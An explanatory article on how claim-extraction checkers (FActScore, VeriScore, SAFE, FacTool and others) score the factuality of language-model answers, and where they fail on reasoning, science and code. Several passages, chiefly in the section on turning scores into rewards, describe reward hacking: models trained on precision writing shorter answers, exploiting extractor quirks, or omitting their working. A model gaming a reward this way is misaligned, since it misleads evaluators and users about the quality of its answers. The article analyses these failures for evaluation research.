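# Claim extraction for reasoning, science and code answers

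## How claim extraction works, and why it was built on biographies

Claim extraction is a method for checking long text that a language model has written. A program splits the text into short statements, called claims, looks up evidence for each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. The text's score is the share of its claims that pass. Researchers use these scores to compare models and, more recently, to train them. The method is also called "decompose-then-verify", and *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) still describes it as the dominant way to measure factuality in long answers.

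*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with a system of the same name, usually written FActScore. The paper argues that a sentence is too big a unit to mark right or wrong. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of them mixed statements supported by the evidence with unsupported ones. Earlier graders either used a "partially supported" label, which people apply inconsistently, or gave a sentence zero for any error, which scores a biography with one wrong date per sentence the same as one that is entirely invented.

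### One sentence, three stages

Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Elsa Marwick, an invented botanist, and the answer includes this sentence: "She was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1871, who described two new species of moss and later taught at the University of Leeds."

The first stage is extraction. FActScore hands each sentence to an extractor, in this case the language model InstructGPT, with a few worked examples and the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". A reasonable result would be six claims:

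1. She was Scottish.
2. She was a botanist.
3. She was born in Perth.
4. She was born in 1871.
5. She described two new species of moss.
6. She taught at the University of Leeds.

Min and colleagues call each of these an "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. "Atomic claim" is a safer term, because nobody has yet checked whether the sentence is true.

None of the six is self-contained, because each needs the surrounding text to be understood. "She was a botanist" could be about anyone, while a self-contained version would be "Elsa Marwick was a botanist". FActScore leaves the pronoun in place, which partly works because the later stages are given the name of the person whose biography is being checked.

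FActScore then takes its evidence from English Wikipedia. The automated version splits the subject's article into short passages, and a search model picks the five that best match the claim. Suppose Marwick's article describes her as a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1874, who named two mosses, but contains nothing about teaching.

In the last stage, a verifier, usually another language model, receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". Four of the six claims pass. The birth year fails because the article contradicts it. The Leeds claim may well be true, but it fails because the article doesn't mention Marwick teaching there. FActScore labels both claims "unsupported", so the label can mean that a claim is false or only that the article doesn't confirm it. To see how much this mattered, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for support for 30 unsupported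 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found it for three.

### From verdicts to a number

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

P = S / T

and the Marwick sentence scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A model's FActScore is the average of P over all its answers, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. The second is plainly a simplification. Marwick's nationality counts for as much as her mosses.

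Precision has an obvious hole. A model that writes one safe sentence and stops gets a perfect score. Min and colleagues knew this, and advised people to report the number of claims and the rate of refusals next to the score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, a later system for subjects beyond biography, instead build length into the metric, with a formula they took from another checker called SAFE. It adds a recall term,

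R = min(1, S / K)

where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two terms,

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and it is zero when no claim has support. With K = 20, three imaginary answers to the same question come out like this:

| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | P | R | F1@20 |
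|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Long | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The short answer scores much lower, as it should. Doubling the length gains the long answer very little, because recall stops growing at K. The scores also depend on the choice of K. Raising it to 30 lowers the score of the same medium answer from 0.72 to 0.60. Shifts of this size happen in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that a different pool of models gave a different median, which moved F1@K by more than 0.1 on identical answers.

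This "recall" also only counts true claims. Min and colleagues print a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Twenty other true claims about Mary would give full recall without filling that gap. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts how many of a question's reference facts the answer covers.

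### Why biographies

Min and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing biographies. Biographies are objective and specific, so a person can usually check a claim from one by looking it up. Their subjects span many nationalities and professions, and range from the famous to the obscure. Wikipedia also covers people reasonably well and is mostly consistent. These properties make the stated assumptions roughly true, which they wouldn't be for film criticism.

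The annotation results support this. When two people labelled the same text, they agreed on between 88% and 96% of the claims, depending on the model that wrote it. The remaining disagreements show that even biographies contain claims that are hard to judge. One was over whether Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor". His Wikipedia article has the word in its title, but metal detectors had existed for decades when he patented his.

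A reader can judge each fact in a biography without the others. The formula needs this property, though it is not among the three assumptions. An error in Marwick's birth year doesn't affect whether she is a botanist or whether the mosses are hers. The extractor is instructed to produce "independent facts", and the score adds up the separate verdicts. Song and colleagues make the related observation that biographies "rarely go beyond introducing entities and events".

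The claims aren't always independent, as the human annotators found. One model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a particular programme, and the extractor produced two claims from this: that Garcia appeared in it, and that it is a TV show. The annotators found no support for the first, so they marked the second "Irrelevant", whether or not it was true. That label also covered material that was off-topic for other reasons, and the published percentages show that irrelevant claims counted against the score. The automated verifier offers only "True" and "False", so automated checking lost this small allowance for dependence between claims.

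For the human study, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly across levels of fame and regions of the world. They asked three commercial systems of the time for a biography of each person: InstructGPT, ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web. One group of freelancers corrected the claims that InstructGPT had extracted, and a second group checked the corrected claims against Wikipedia. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 claims and cost about $4 to correct and check.

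InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure. For all three systems, claims late in a text scored lower than early ones. Min and colleagues suspect this is partly because early errors carry forward, which is again a form of dependence between claims. The models are long obsolete, but the automated version of the scoring has lasted. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. The team used it to score 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 by hand.

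### The same text, a different extractor

ChatGPT's score of 58.3% depends partly on the extractor. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested this by running several extractors, with the same verifier, over the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 models. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the extractor.

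Most of that spread comes from one extractor, which relied on a grammatical parser and turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Among extractors that prompt a language model to split the text, the range was only 33.0% to 35.3%. Yet one of them found 20.2 claims per biography and another found 43.5, though both produced an average precision of 33.0%. Any metric that counts supported claims, such as F1@K, would give the two very different scores unless K were adjusted for each extractor.

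Making claims self-contained changes the score much more. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, took the extractor that found 43.5 claims per biography and had a model add each claim's missing context. The number of claims stayed the same, but the average score rose from 33.0% to 46.0%. In a related comparison, 16% of verdicts flipped from false to true, and nearly half of those flips involved replacing a pronoun. So FActScore's unresolved pronouns, such as "she", were lowering models' scores even on biographies, the texts it was built for. The rise doesn't prove that 46% is correct, because the added context can be wrong. A true claim that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera "began his wrestling career" failed after the rewriting step inserted another wrestler's name.

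The choice of verifier also affects the score. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) compare their results using freely available models with the original ones. The same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1% or 59.9% under the two original verifiers, and 50.1% when both the extractor and the verifier change. Scores for the ten models they compared correlate above 0.99 across these set-ups, although GPT-4 and ChatGPT swap places at the top in one of them. The method is therefore fairly robust for ranking models on biographies, but the absolute percentage means little unless the extractor and verifier are reported with it.

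### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its answers a numerical reward and adjusting the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. For a maths problem with a known solution, a program can compare the final answer with that solution and return 1 or 0. A page of prose about a botanist has no such answer key, but the claim score can be used instead. The claims are extracted and verified, and P or some variant of it becomes the reward.

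*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the offline version, the model writes ten answers to each question before training begins. The scorer picks a pair with clearly different precision, and training pushes the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. In the online version, the scorer runs during training on answers the model has just written, so it has to be fast. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

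Their online method compares answers within a group. Suppose four answers to one question have precision 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. The average is 0.7, so the first two get a negative signal (−0.2 and −0.1), the third gets none, and the last gets +0.3. If the last answer contained only two claims, this training step makes the model slightly more likely to write two-claim answers. When Chen and colleagues rewarded factuality alone, answers became shorter and less detailed. This is a case of reward hacking, where the reward goes up without the model doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

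Researchers disagree about whether a better-designed claim reward makes models more factual. Chen and colleagues report large gains, while Amatya and colleagues found almost none when they retrained five methods on a common model. One difficulty is that training can exploit extractor quirks that would be measurement error in a leaderboard, because phrasing that happens to split into more supported claims earns more reward. The signal is also noisy. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two claim lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

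### What biographies mostly lack

Much of what people ask language models for is unlike a biography. Biographies contain very little of the three kinds of content that matter here.

Inferential content follows from something else. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) gives an example in which a model works out two unknown coordinates, p and q, by setting slopes equal. It correctly finds that p = 8, then reaches (q + 5)/11 = −3/2 and concludes that q = −16.5, forgetting to subtract the 5 (the right value is −21.5). The last line adds p and q to get −8.5. The addition is correct but the answer to the question is wrong, and no encyclopedia passage will help a verifier decide which of these to report. The verdict depends on the premises, the earlier statements that the step relies on. Biographies rarely contain more inference than an age at death worked out from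 two dates.

Quantitative content is a measured or computed number. Liu and colleagues use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An extractor that splits this into atomic claims will produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion and may now be false. If the extractor keeps the sentence whole, the entire claim is judged false even when only the year is wrong. Biographies also contain many numbers, but most are dates, which need no unit or rounding. When a model computes a figure itself, such as a growth rate from two populations, that figure may not appear in any document.

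Procedural content consists of steps or code for someone to carry out. A model might offer this line of Python as a way to average a list of numbers:

`def average(numbers): return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`

An extractor could turn the function into the claim "this function returns the average of a list", and a verifier with a search engine would probably accept that. But running the function on an empty list would show that it divides by zero and crashes.

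## Moving to other subjects: which sentences contain a checkable claim

FActScore turns every sentence into claims, which causes problems when an answer contains an analogy, an opinion or advice. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that compares betacyanin, a red plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. An extractor that treats everything as a claim will extract one from this comparison, the verifier will find no evidence for it, and the model will lose points.

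Song and colleagues' checker, VeriScore, drops the assumption that every sentence can be checked. If a sentence contains nothing to verify, the extractor returns "No verifiable claim" and VeriScore excludes the sentence from its calculation.

### An event or a state

Song and colleagues say that verifiable claims describe a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers". An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993. A state is a condition that holds, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. The modifiers are details of time, place and identity that identify what the claim is about. The claim about NVIDIA therefore keeps its year and place, which FActScore's extractor would probably have split off.

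The extractor's prompt adds exclusions for stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions, but keeps scientific, historical and biographical text. It also includes an instruction to focus on "the named entities and numbers in the sentence". In one worked example, the writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back", then speculates that NBA history might have been different had Garnett played elsewhere. The extraction shown in the prompt keeps the claim that Garnett said those words and omits the speculation.

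VeriScore extracts claims from one sentence at a time, using a sliding window of up to three sentences before it and one after, plus the user's question if there is one. This context lets the extractor fill in names that FActScore left as pronouns. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that a fixed window can miss context from further back, and its own extractor reads the whole answer. This matters more for technical writing than for biographies, since a derivation may define a symbol ten sentences before using it.

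### The comparison with SAFE

Wei and colleagues had also tried to get beyond biographies with SAFE, released a few months earlier. It extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, almost unchanged. A second prompt replaces vague references, a third discards claims that aren't relevant to the question, and Google Search supplies the evidence.

Song and colleagues objected that the extraction prompt was still written for biographies and that Wei and colleagues had validated the system only on biographies. They also found the extra steps slow, at 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 when run one after another. In a trial on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One gave the construction date of a Sicilian castle in an answer to a question about castles.

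To compare the two extractors, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight collections, including Wikipedia articles, web pages, short stories and personal anecdotes from Reddit. Three annotators compared the two lists of claims for each text and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of the 360 judgements, and only slightly in 19 of those.

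Their comments explain the result. SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better", which is an opinion, and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which nobody can look up. It had also produced "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes". It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports the last claim, the model gets four points for one statement.

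This is good evidence that SAFE extracts too much, though the test favoured VeriScore. The annotators' instructions matched VeriScore's design goal. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which might have filtered out "3.2 is a number".

### Fewer claims, and longer ones

Song and colleagues next ran their extractor on GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts from each of several collections. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 1.71 in answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which asks for lay explanations, and 0.03 in fiction. The fiction figure is reassuring because stories shouldn't yield claims. The figure for lay explanations may be lower than for biographies because explanations contain fewer facts, or because they state facts in forms that the extractor misses.

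The claims also get longer. FActScore's claims from biographies averaged 7 words, against 12 for VeriScore's claims from lay explanations. Some of these can't be shortened without damage. One answer asserted that Andrew Johnson's impeachment had set a precedent, namely that Congress should keep impeachment for clear and serious misconduct and not use it over political disagreements. An extractor looking for atomic claims might produce:

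1. Andrew Johnson was impeached.
2. Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent.
3. Impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct.

The first claim is true and easy to look up. The second doesn't say what the precedent was. The third is an opinion about how impeachment ought to work, but the original was a historical statement about what people concluded from one case. A verifier could pass all three without checking the original statement.

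VeriScore's definition avoids this by letting the claim stay long, but it doesn't specify exactly when to stop splitting, and Song and colleagues call it a working definition. They discuss a sentence in which Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. They can't tell whether it describes one state, or an event and two states. Three annotators tried to verify this claim, and each gave a different verdict.

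Changing the subject also changes which models score well. On biographies, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 37.6 and the much smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat scored 14.1. On lay explanations, the small model scored slightly higher, 57.9 to 56.2. Only 49% of its claims were supported, compared with 59% of Claude's, but it wrote about 50% more sentences, and the extra supported claims raised its F1@K. So a ranking on biographies is a poor guide to which models explain things correctly, and the ranking on explanations partly measures length.

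### When the search finds nothing

To test verification, Song and colleagues had people check 320 extracted claims by hand. For each claim, the annotators read the titles and short snippets of up to ten Google results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

In 128 of the 135 inconclusive cases, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. In the other seven, they conflicted. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label in all their later experiments.

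As with FActScore, "unsupported" can now mean either false or merely not found. Factual precision on this sample is 0.55, but the annotators had evidence against only 9 of the 144 claims that failed. The share of claims that are true could therefore be anywhere from 55%, if every inconclusive claim is false, to 97%, if every one is true.

A better search may not settle the inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues picked 15 of them and looked further. Two were too vague to verify. Reading the full web page confirmed one, and a popular science article weakly contradicted another. They found nothing decisive on the remaining 11.

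Explanations seem especially likely to be marked unsupported. The supported claims from GPT-4o's lay explanations and non-fiction passages read like encyclopedia entries. One unsupported claim was that spreading a load over several axles reduces the stress on a train's parts. This is sensible engineering, but a verifier that matches claims against snippets can support it only if a page states it almost directly. When such a score is used as a training reward, as VeriScore later was, a model could earn more reward by replacing mechanisms with facts that have their own web pages.

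Fatahi Bayat and colleagues keep the uncertain cases separate. Their checker labels each statement supported, unsupported or undecidable, and computes a hallucination score

H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

where U is the number of unsupported statements, D the number of undecidable ones and V the number of statements checked. An answer with 16 checked statements, of which 2 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, gets (2 + 2)/4 = 1. Counting the undecidable ones in full would raise this to 1.5. The square root keeps a long answer from hiding its errors behind a mass of correct statements.

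The half weight is a judgement call, but the separate label is useful in itself. For example, the larger of two Llama 3.1 models had lower factual precision than the smaller one on difficult prompts, but the labels showed that a smaller share of its statements was unsupported. It scored lower because it used more words like "solid" and "well-known", which the checker tended to mark undecidable.

Some newer systems keep the distinction. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, uses three labels and judges each sentence as a whole, with the full report as context. *LLMpedia* (2026), which generates an encyclopedia from a model's own knowledge, reports the share of unverifiable claims separately from the share of false ones.

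### Three sentences that are unlike a biography

The sentences below are invented. The analysis applies VeriScore's written definition and prompt to them by hand, so it shows what the wording permits, not how the program behaves.

1. "Mercury is liquid at room temperature because it is denser than lead."
2. "If the matrix is singular, the method fails."
3. "To dilute the acid, pour the water into it."

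The mercury sentence contains two states and a causal link. Both states are true, since mercury is liquid at room temperature and denser than lead. The link is false, because gold is denser than either metal and is solid. A single-state rule encourages the extractor to write two claims. Both would pass, and a wrong explanation would score 2 out of 2. The prompt allows one embedded clause, so an extractor could keep the sentence whole. But the definition includes modifiers to identify things, which the "because" clause doesn't do. The definition therefore gives no clear reason to keep that clause, even though it is the part of the sentence that most needs checking.

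In the second sentence, the matrix is a grid of numbers, the coefficients in a set of simultaneous equations, and it is singular when the equations have no unique solution. Whether the sentence counts as a claim depends on how the extractor interprets "if". The prompt excludes hypotheticals and gives "would be" and the subjunctive as examples, but this sentence contains neither. It states a general rule, which is true or false even if no one ever encounters a singular matrix. An extractor might still drop the sentence, or keep only "the method fails", which is a different and probably false claim.

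*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt from *FactBench* that takes the opposite approach and counts a claim as verifiable if it states its own condition. This rule works better for mathematics and code, where much of the useful content has the form "if this, then that". The claim would still need to name the method, and that name may be outside VeriScore's window.

The third sentence is dangerous advice because pouring water into concentrated acid can make the mixture boil and spit. Chemists add the acid to the water instead. VeriScore's prompt explicitly excludes instructions, so the sentence has no effect on the score of an answer that also contains facts. An answer made up only of instructions has no supported claims, so its F1@K is zero even if the steps are safe.

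Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sort the parts of an answer into types and send only statements of fact and more debatable assertions to the verifier. They exclude instructions and a type called "data format", which includes code and equations. The one-line averaging function that crashes on an empty list would be excluded as "data format", so the score would depend on whatever the model wrote around it. This is reasonable for a benchmark of factual questions, and the team also filtered out prompts that call for problem solving. But it becomes a problem if someone uses the score to judge a whole technical answer.

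### A science benchmark that still asks for biographies

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built FactScore-STEM-Geo, a version of FActScore with 400 questions on science and geography. They needed test questions beyond biographies for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, which studied how well one can spot a model's errors by asking it the same question several times and seeing which claims recur.

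The questions cover four categories: chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body, and mountains. In each category, Bouchard and colleagues took the 100 entries with the longest Wikipedia articles and asked the model to write some facts about each one. Although the subjects are new, the answers are still in effect biographies, now of elements or mountains. Even for scientific laws, the model has to give facts about the law, not derive it or calculate with it.

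The rest of the system is similar. In the extraction prompt, a fact normally has the form "subject + verb + object", and the worked examples are about an astronaut, a video game and a university. A filter removes subjective claims. Its prompt lists "significant" as a word that suggests a value judgement, but in a scientific answer the word may refer to a statistical result. Like FActScore, the verifier rejects anything that isn't in the Wikipedia article. *LLMpedia*'s extraction prompt similarly requires each claim to have one predicate and include the subject's name.

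Changing the subject made errors harder to spot, even when the form stayed the same. Bouchard and colleagues measured how often a correct claim received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across five models, the best claim-level methods reached 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the new questions.

Two of the researchers also audited the extractor. They read 410 claims from 15 answers, three from each science and geography category and three biographies. All but one (99.8%) were faithful, meaning they correctly reported what the answer said. Another 13 (3.2%) weren't self-contained, and the auditors found three claims the extractor had missed.

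These are excellent results for answers of this kind, but they don't show that the extractor would pick out the right claims from other kinds of answers. Suppose it split the mercury sentence into its two true halves and dropped the causal link between them. Both claims would pass the tests for being faithful to the answer and making sense alone. The count of missed claims would include the causal link only if an auditor treated it as a separate claim, which a template of subject, verb and object does little to encourage. Answers that consist of "some facts" probably contained few such links to lose.

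Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how much faithfulness and coverage can differ. Three annotators marked which sentences contained a factual claim in 396 Microsoft Copilot answers on a wide range of topics. A language model then broke sentences into smaller pieces of information and judged which of the checkable pieces the extracted claims covered. Claimify is the researchers' own extractor.

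| | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that were faithful | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Factual sentences that yielded a claim | 99.5% | 67.8% | 93.9% |
| Non-factual sentences correctly skipped | 6.5% | 97.9% | 88.3% |
| Checkable information covered | 87.4% | 56.1% | 87.6% |

VeriScore's claims were almost perfectly faithful, but it extracted none from about a third of the factual sentences and missed 44% of the checkable information. Errors in the missed information don't lower the model's score. SAFE extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including most of those with no factual content. Claimify did well both at capturing factual content and at skipping sentences without any, though one of its designers was among the annotators.

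Metropolitansky and Larson chose not to score atomicity because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims, and someone could then extract "California exists".

Developers still use different criteria for what counts as a checkable claim. The extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), on when models should use tools, accepts any assertion that could be true or false and tells the extractor to "prefer recall over precision". *LLMpedia*'s prompt excludes opinions, hedged language and vague statements. The first prompt could therefore extract many more claims than the second from a cautious scientific answer full of "may" and "under these conditions".

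## One definition of a claim for each task: facts, arithmetic, code and citations

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues leave code and equations out of their score. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes an older checker of the same name, usually written FacTool, that keeps them in by defining a claim differently for each kind of content. It covers four tasks: answering factual questions, solving maths problems, writing code and reviewing scientific literature. FacTool dates from the same year as FActScore and was tested on answers from the ChatGPT of that time.

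| Task | What counts as one claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | A fact stated in fewer than 15 words | Google Search |
| Maths problems | One arithmetic operation and its result | Python |
| Code | The whole block of code | Python, running generated tests |
| Literature review | A paper's title, year and authors | Google Scholar |

ChatGPT extracts the claims for the facts, maths and citation tasks, so adding a new task mostly requires writing a new definition of a claim in the prompt. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then performs the later steps that need a language model.

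### How each check works

For factual questions, the procedure is close to FActScore's, except that each claim has to be self-contained. The model writes two search queries per claim, reads the snippets that Google returns and decides whether the claim is true. The short-claim rule encourages overlapping claims, like those from SAFE's extractor. One worked example in the prompt turns a sentence about the dating app Tinder into "Tinder only displays the last photos" and "Tinder only displays the last 34 photos". The model can also reach the wrong verdict from good evidence. GPT-4 received snippets giving Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as 0.687, but still accepted the claim that Jupiter is less dense.

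For maths, the extractor lists each operation between known numbers and the result the answer gives for it. The prompt excludes anything containing a variable. For the claim 30 / 3 = 10, the model writes a line of Python such as `print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)`, which prints True or False when run. A single False fails the whole answer, so an answer can fail just because it rounds a result. One answer gave 60444034 / 12 as 5037002.83, which is correct to two decimal places, but the generated check required agreement to within a billionth and printed False.

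Checking code by running it requires expected outputs, but a user who asks for a new function usually has no tests ready. FacTool therefore has the model write three test inputs and three solutions of its own to the problem, then runs every solution on every input in Python. The most common output for each input becomes the "pseudo-golden output", which stands in for the correct one. The code passes if its output matches on all three inputs.

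A problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises that come with their own tests, shows how much depends on the vote. The function should count how often the digit 7 appears in the whole numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. Below 100, only 77 and 78 contribute, so the right count is 3. The function under test returned 2, because it counted 77 once. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each supplied reference solutions for checking it:

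| Model that wrote the reference solutions | Their outputs for n = 100 | Majority | Output under test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| GPT-4 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | Fail |

Two of ChatGPT's three solutions contained the same bug as the function they were checking, and they outvoted the correct one. A correct function would have failed this check. Majority voting removes errors scattered at random, but solutions from one model often contain the same misreading of the problem. In another exercise, the function had to convert a number to binary and put "db" at both ends. For 0, the function under test and all three reference solutions returned "dbdb" instead of "db0db".

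The test inputs can be too narrow as well. A function for counting vowels ignored capital letters but passed because the generated inputs, "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful", were all lowercase. All three reference solutions handled capitals, so an input with a capital vowel would have exposed the bug. The one-line averaging function that crashes on an empty list would pass too, unless one of the three inputs was an empty list and most of the reference solutions handled it.

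For citations, FacTool searches Google Scholar for the title and takes the first result. The title and year must match exactly, apart from capitalization, and a model checks that every surname in the citation appears in Scholar's author list. This strict matching rejected a genuine paper on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy because of its title. FacTool also doesn't check whether the cited paper is a suitable source, which is a larger gap that Chern and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An answer could cite the real paper that introduced the language model BERT as evidence that coffee lowers blood pressure, and the citation would pass.

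### Scores for claims and scores for answers

To test the system, Chern and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 50 factual questions, 100 maths problems, the 164 HumanEval exercises and 100 requests for scientific writing with citations. The maths problems were school word problems with larger numbers swapped in. They labelled the facts, calculations and citations by hand, and used HumanEval's tests to check the code.

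The reported F1 scores rate the checker, whereas F1@K rates an answer. Precision is the share of passed claims that were correct, and recall is the share of correct claims that passed. F1 is their harmonic mean. The table gives the scores for the version that uses GPT-4. The "pass everything" columns, calculated from the published label counts, show what a checker would score if it approved every claim or every answer.

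| Task | Claims | Claims, pass everything | Answers | Answers, pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 89.09 | 86.3 | 71.79 | 63.0 |
| Maths | 98.97 | 92.8 | 80.36 | 63.9 |
| Code | 92.11 | about 80 | 92.11 | about 80 |
| Citations | 95.24 | 30.1 | 94.74 | 18.2 |

Most of the facts and calculations were correct, so approving everything would get a high F1 on them, which makes FacTool's 89.09 on facts unimpressive. FacTool made the biggest difference on citations. ChatGPT got 153 of 186 citations wrong, and FacTool passed none of those. GPT-4 without any tools, prompted with three worked examples, scored only 36.71 on the same citations because it accepted so many false ones.

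Code has the same score in both columns because each answer is a single claim. That makes the score easy to interpret, but a failed check doesn't show which line is wrong. The published rates imply that about a dozen faulty programs passed and about half a dozen working ones failed.

For facts and maths, scores are 17 to 19 points lower for whole answers than for claims, but for quite different reasons. A factual answer counts as correct only if all its claims are correct, so a checker's mistakes accumulate across claims. The GPT-4 version wrongly rejected 26 of 177 correct claims, about 15%. If those rejections fell at random, an answer with five correct claims would pass with probability 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. In the test, 14 of the 23 fully correct answers passed. A more accurate checker would narrow the gap between claim and answer scores.

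It would do very little for maths. FacTool caught all 38 wrong calculations in the sample, but 53 of the 100 final answers were wrong, and about 20 of those passed because FacTool found no faulty arithmetic in them.

### The price of 5,364,765 glasses

One answer that passed was to a problem in which Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs 60% of that, or $3. Because the number of glasses is odd, 2,682,383 cost $5 and 2,682,382 cost $3, for a total of $21,459,061.

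ChatGPT correctly wrote the total as 5x + 3(5,364,765 − x), where x is the number of full-price glasses, and simplified it to 2x + 16,094,295. It should then have set x to about half the glasses. Instead, it set the total equal to 5,364,765 × 5 = 26,823,825, as if there were no discount. Solving for x then made every glass full-price, and the final answer of $26,823,825 was about 25% too high.

Every calculation in the answer is correct, including the multiplication. The mistake is the assumption that this product is Kylar's total cost, which contradicts the question. Because the assumption isn't an arithmetic operation, it doesn't appear in any claim under FacTool's definition.

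The log of this case also shows that a generated check can test nothing. Although the prompt excluded variables, the extractor returned the equation 2x + 16,094,295 = total cost. To test it, GPT-4 wrote Python that set x to 5 and the total cost to 16,094,305, which is the value of the left-hand side when x is 5, so the program could only print True.

Chern and colleagues suggest that fine-grained verdicts could serve as a reward for improving models, though they trained none. A reward based on this maths check would give the glasses answer full marks. An answer with no calculations would also pass under the stated rule, since it would contain nothing to mark False, so a model might learn to leave out its working. With the code check, training would favour bugs that the reference solutions share and would penalise a function that correctly returned "db0db".

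Scoring claims instead of whole answers can also change a ranking. When the team used FacTool to compare five chatbots on 60 prompts, Claude-v1 scored higher than Bard on claims (64.0% to 61.2%) but lower on whole answers (26.7% to 33.3%). The difference on whole answers is only four prompts, so it is weak evidence about the two models.

Even with a broader definition of a claim, the share of correct claims can be a poor guide to whether the whole answer is correct. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on very difficult maths problems, human annotators judged whole reasoning steps, which can include assumptions like the one about the glasses. They marked 58% of 1,860 steps as correct. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout, but an average over steps would make them look half right because more than half of the model's steps were correct.

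### Several kinds of claim in one document

FacTool applies one definition of a claim per task, which works if an answer contains only one kind of content, but a research report contains several. A fact-checker can instead choose a tool for each claim. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested an agent that can search the web, search scholarly databases or run code, and can answer "uncertain" when the evidence is weak. On 95 ready-made claims, it answered "uncertain" on six and was right on 97.8% of the rest. But the same model, GPT-5.4, was right on 97.9% of all 95 with web search alone, and on 96.8% with no tools. These claims were too easy to test whether choosing among tools helps.

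Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, write several definitions into a single standard. ScientistOne is a system that runs computer-science experiments and writes papers about them. The standard names four types of claim and the evidence each one needs:

- A citation needs a real publication whose content fits the way the paper describes it.
- A number needs a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment log.
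- A description of a method needs code that does what it describes.
- A conclusion needs supporting claims from which it follows.

The citation rule covers the case of BERT and blood pressure. While ScientistOne writes a paper, a model compares what the draft says about each cited work with that work's abstract. This can catch a plainly irrelevant source, but the abstract may not be enough to verify a detailed claim.

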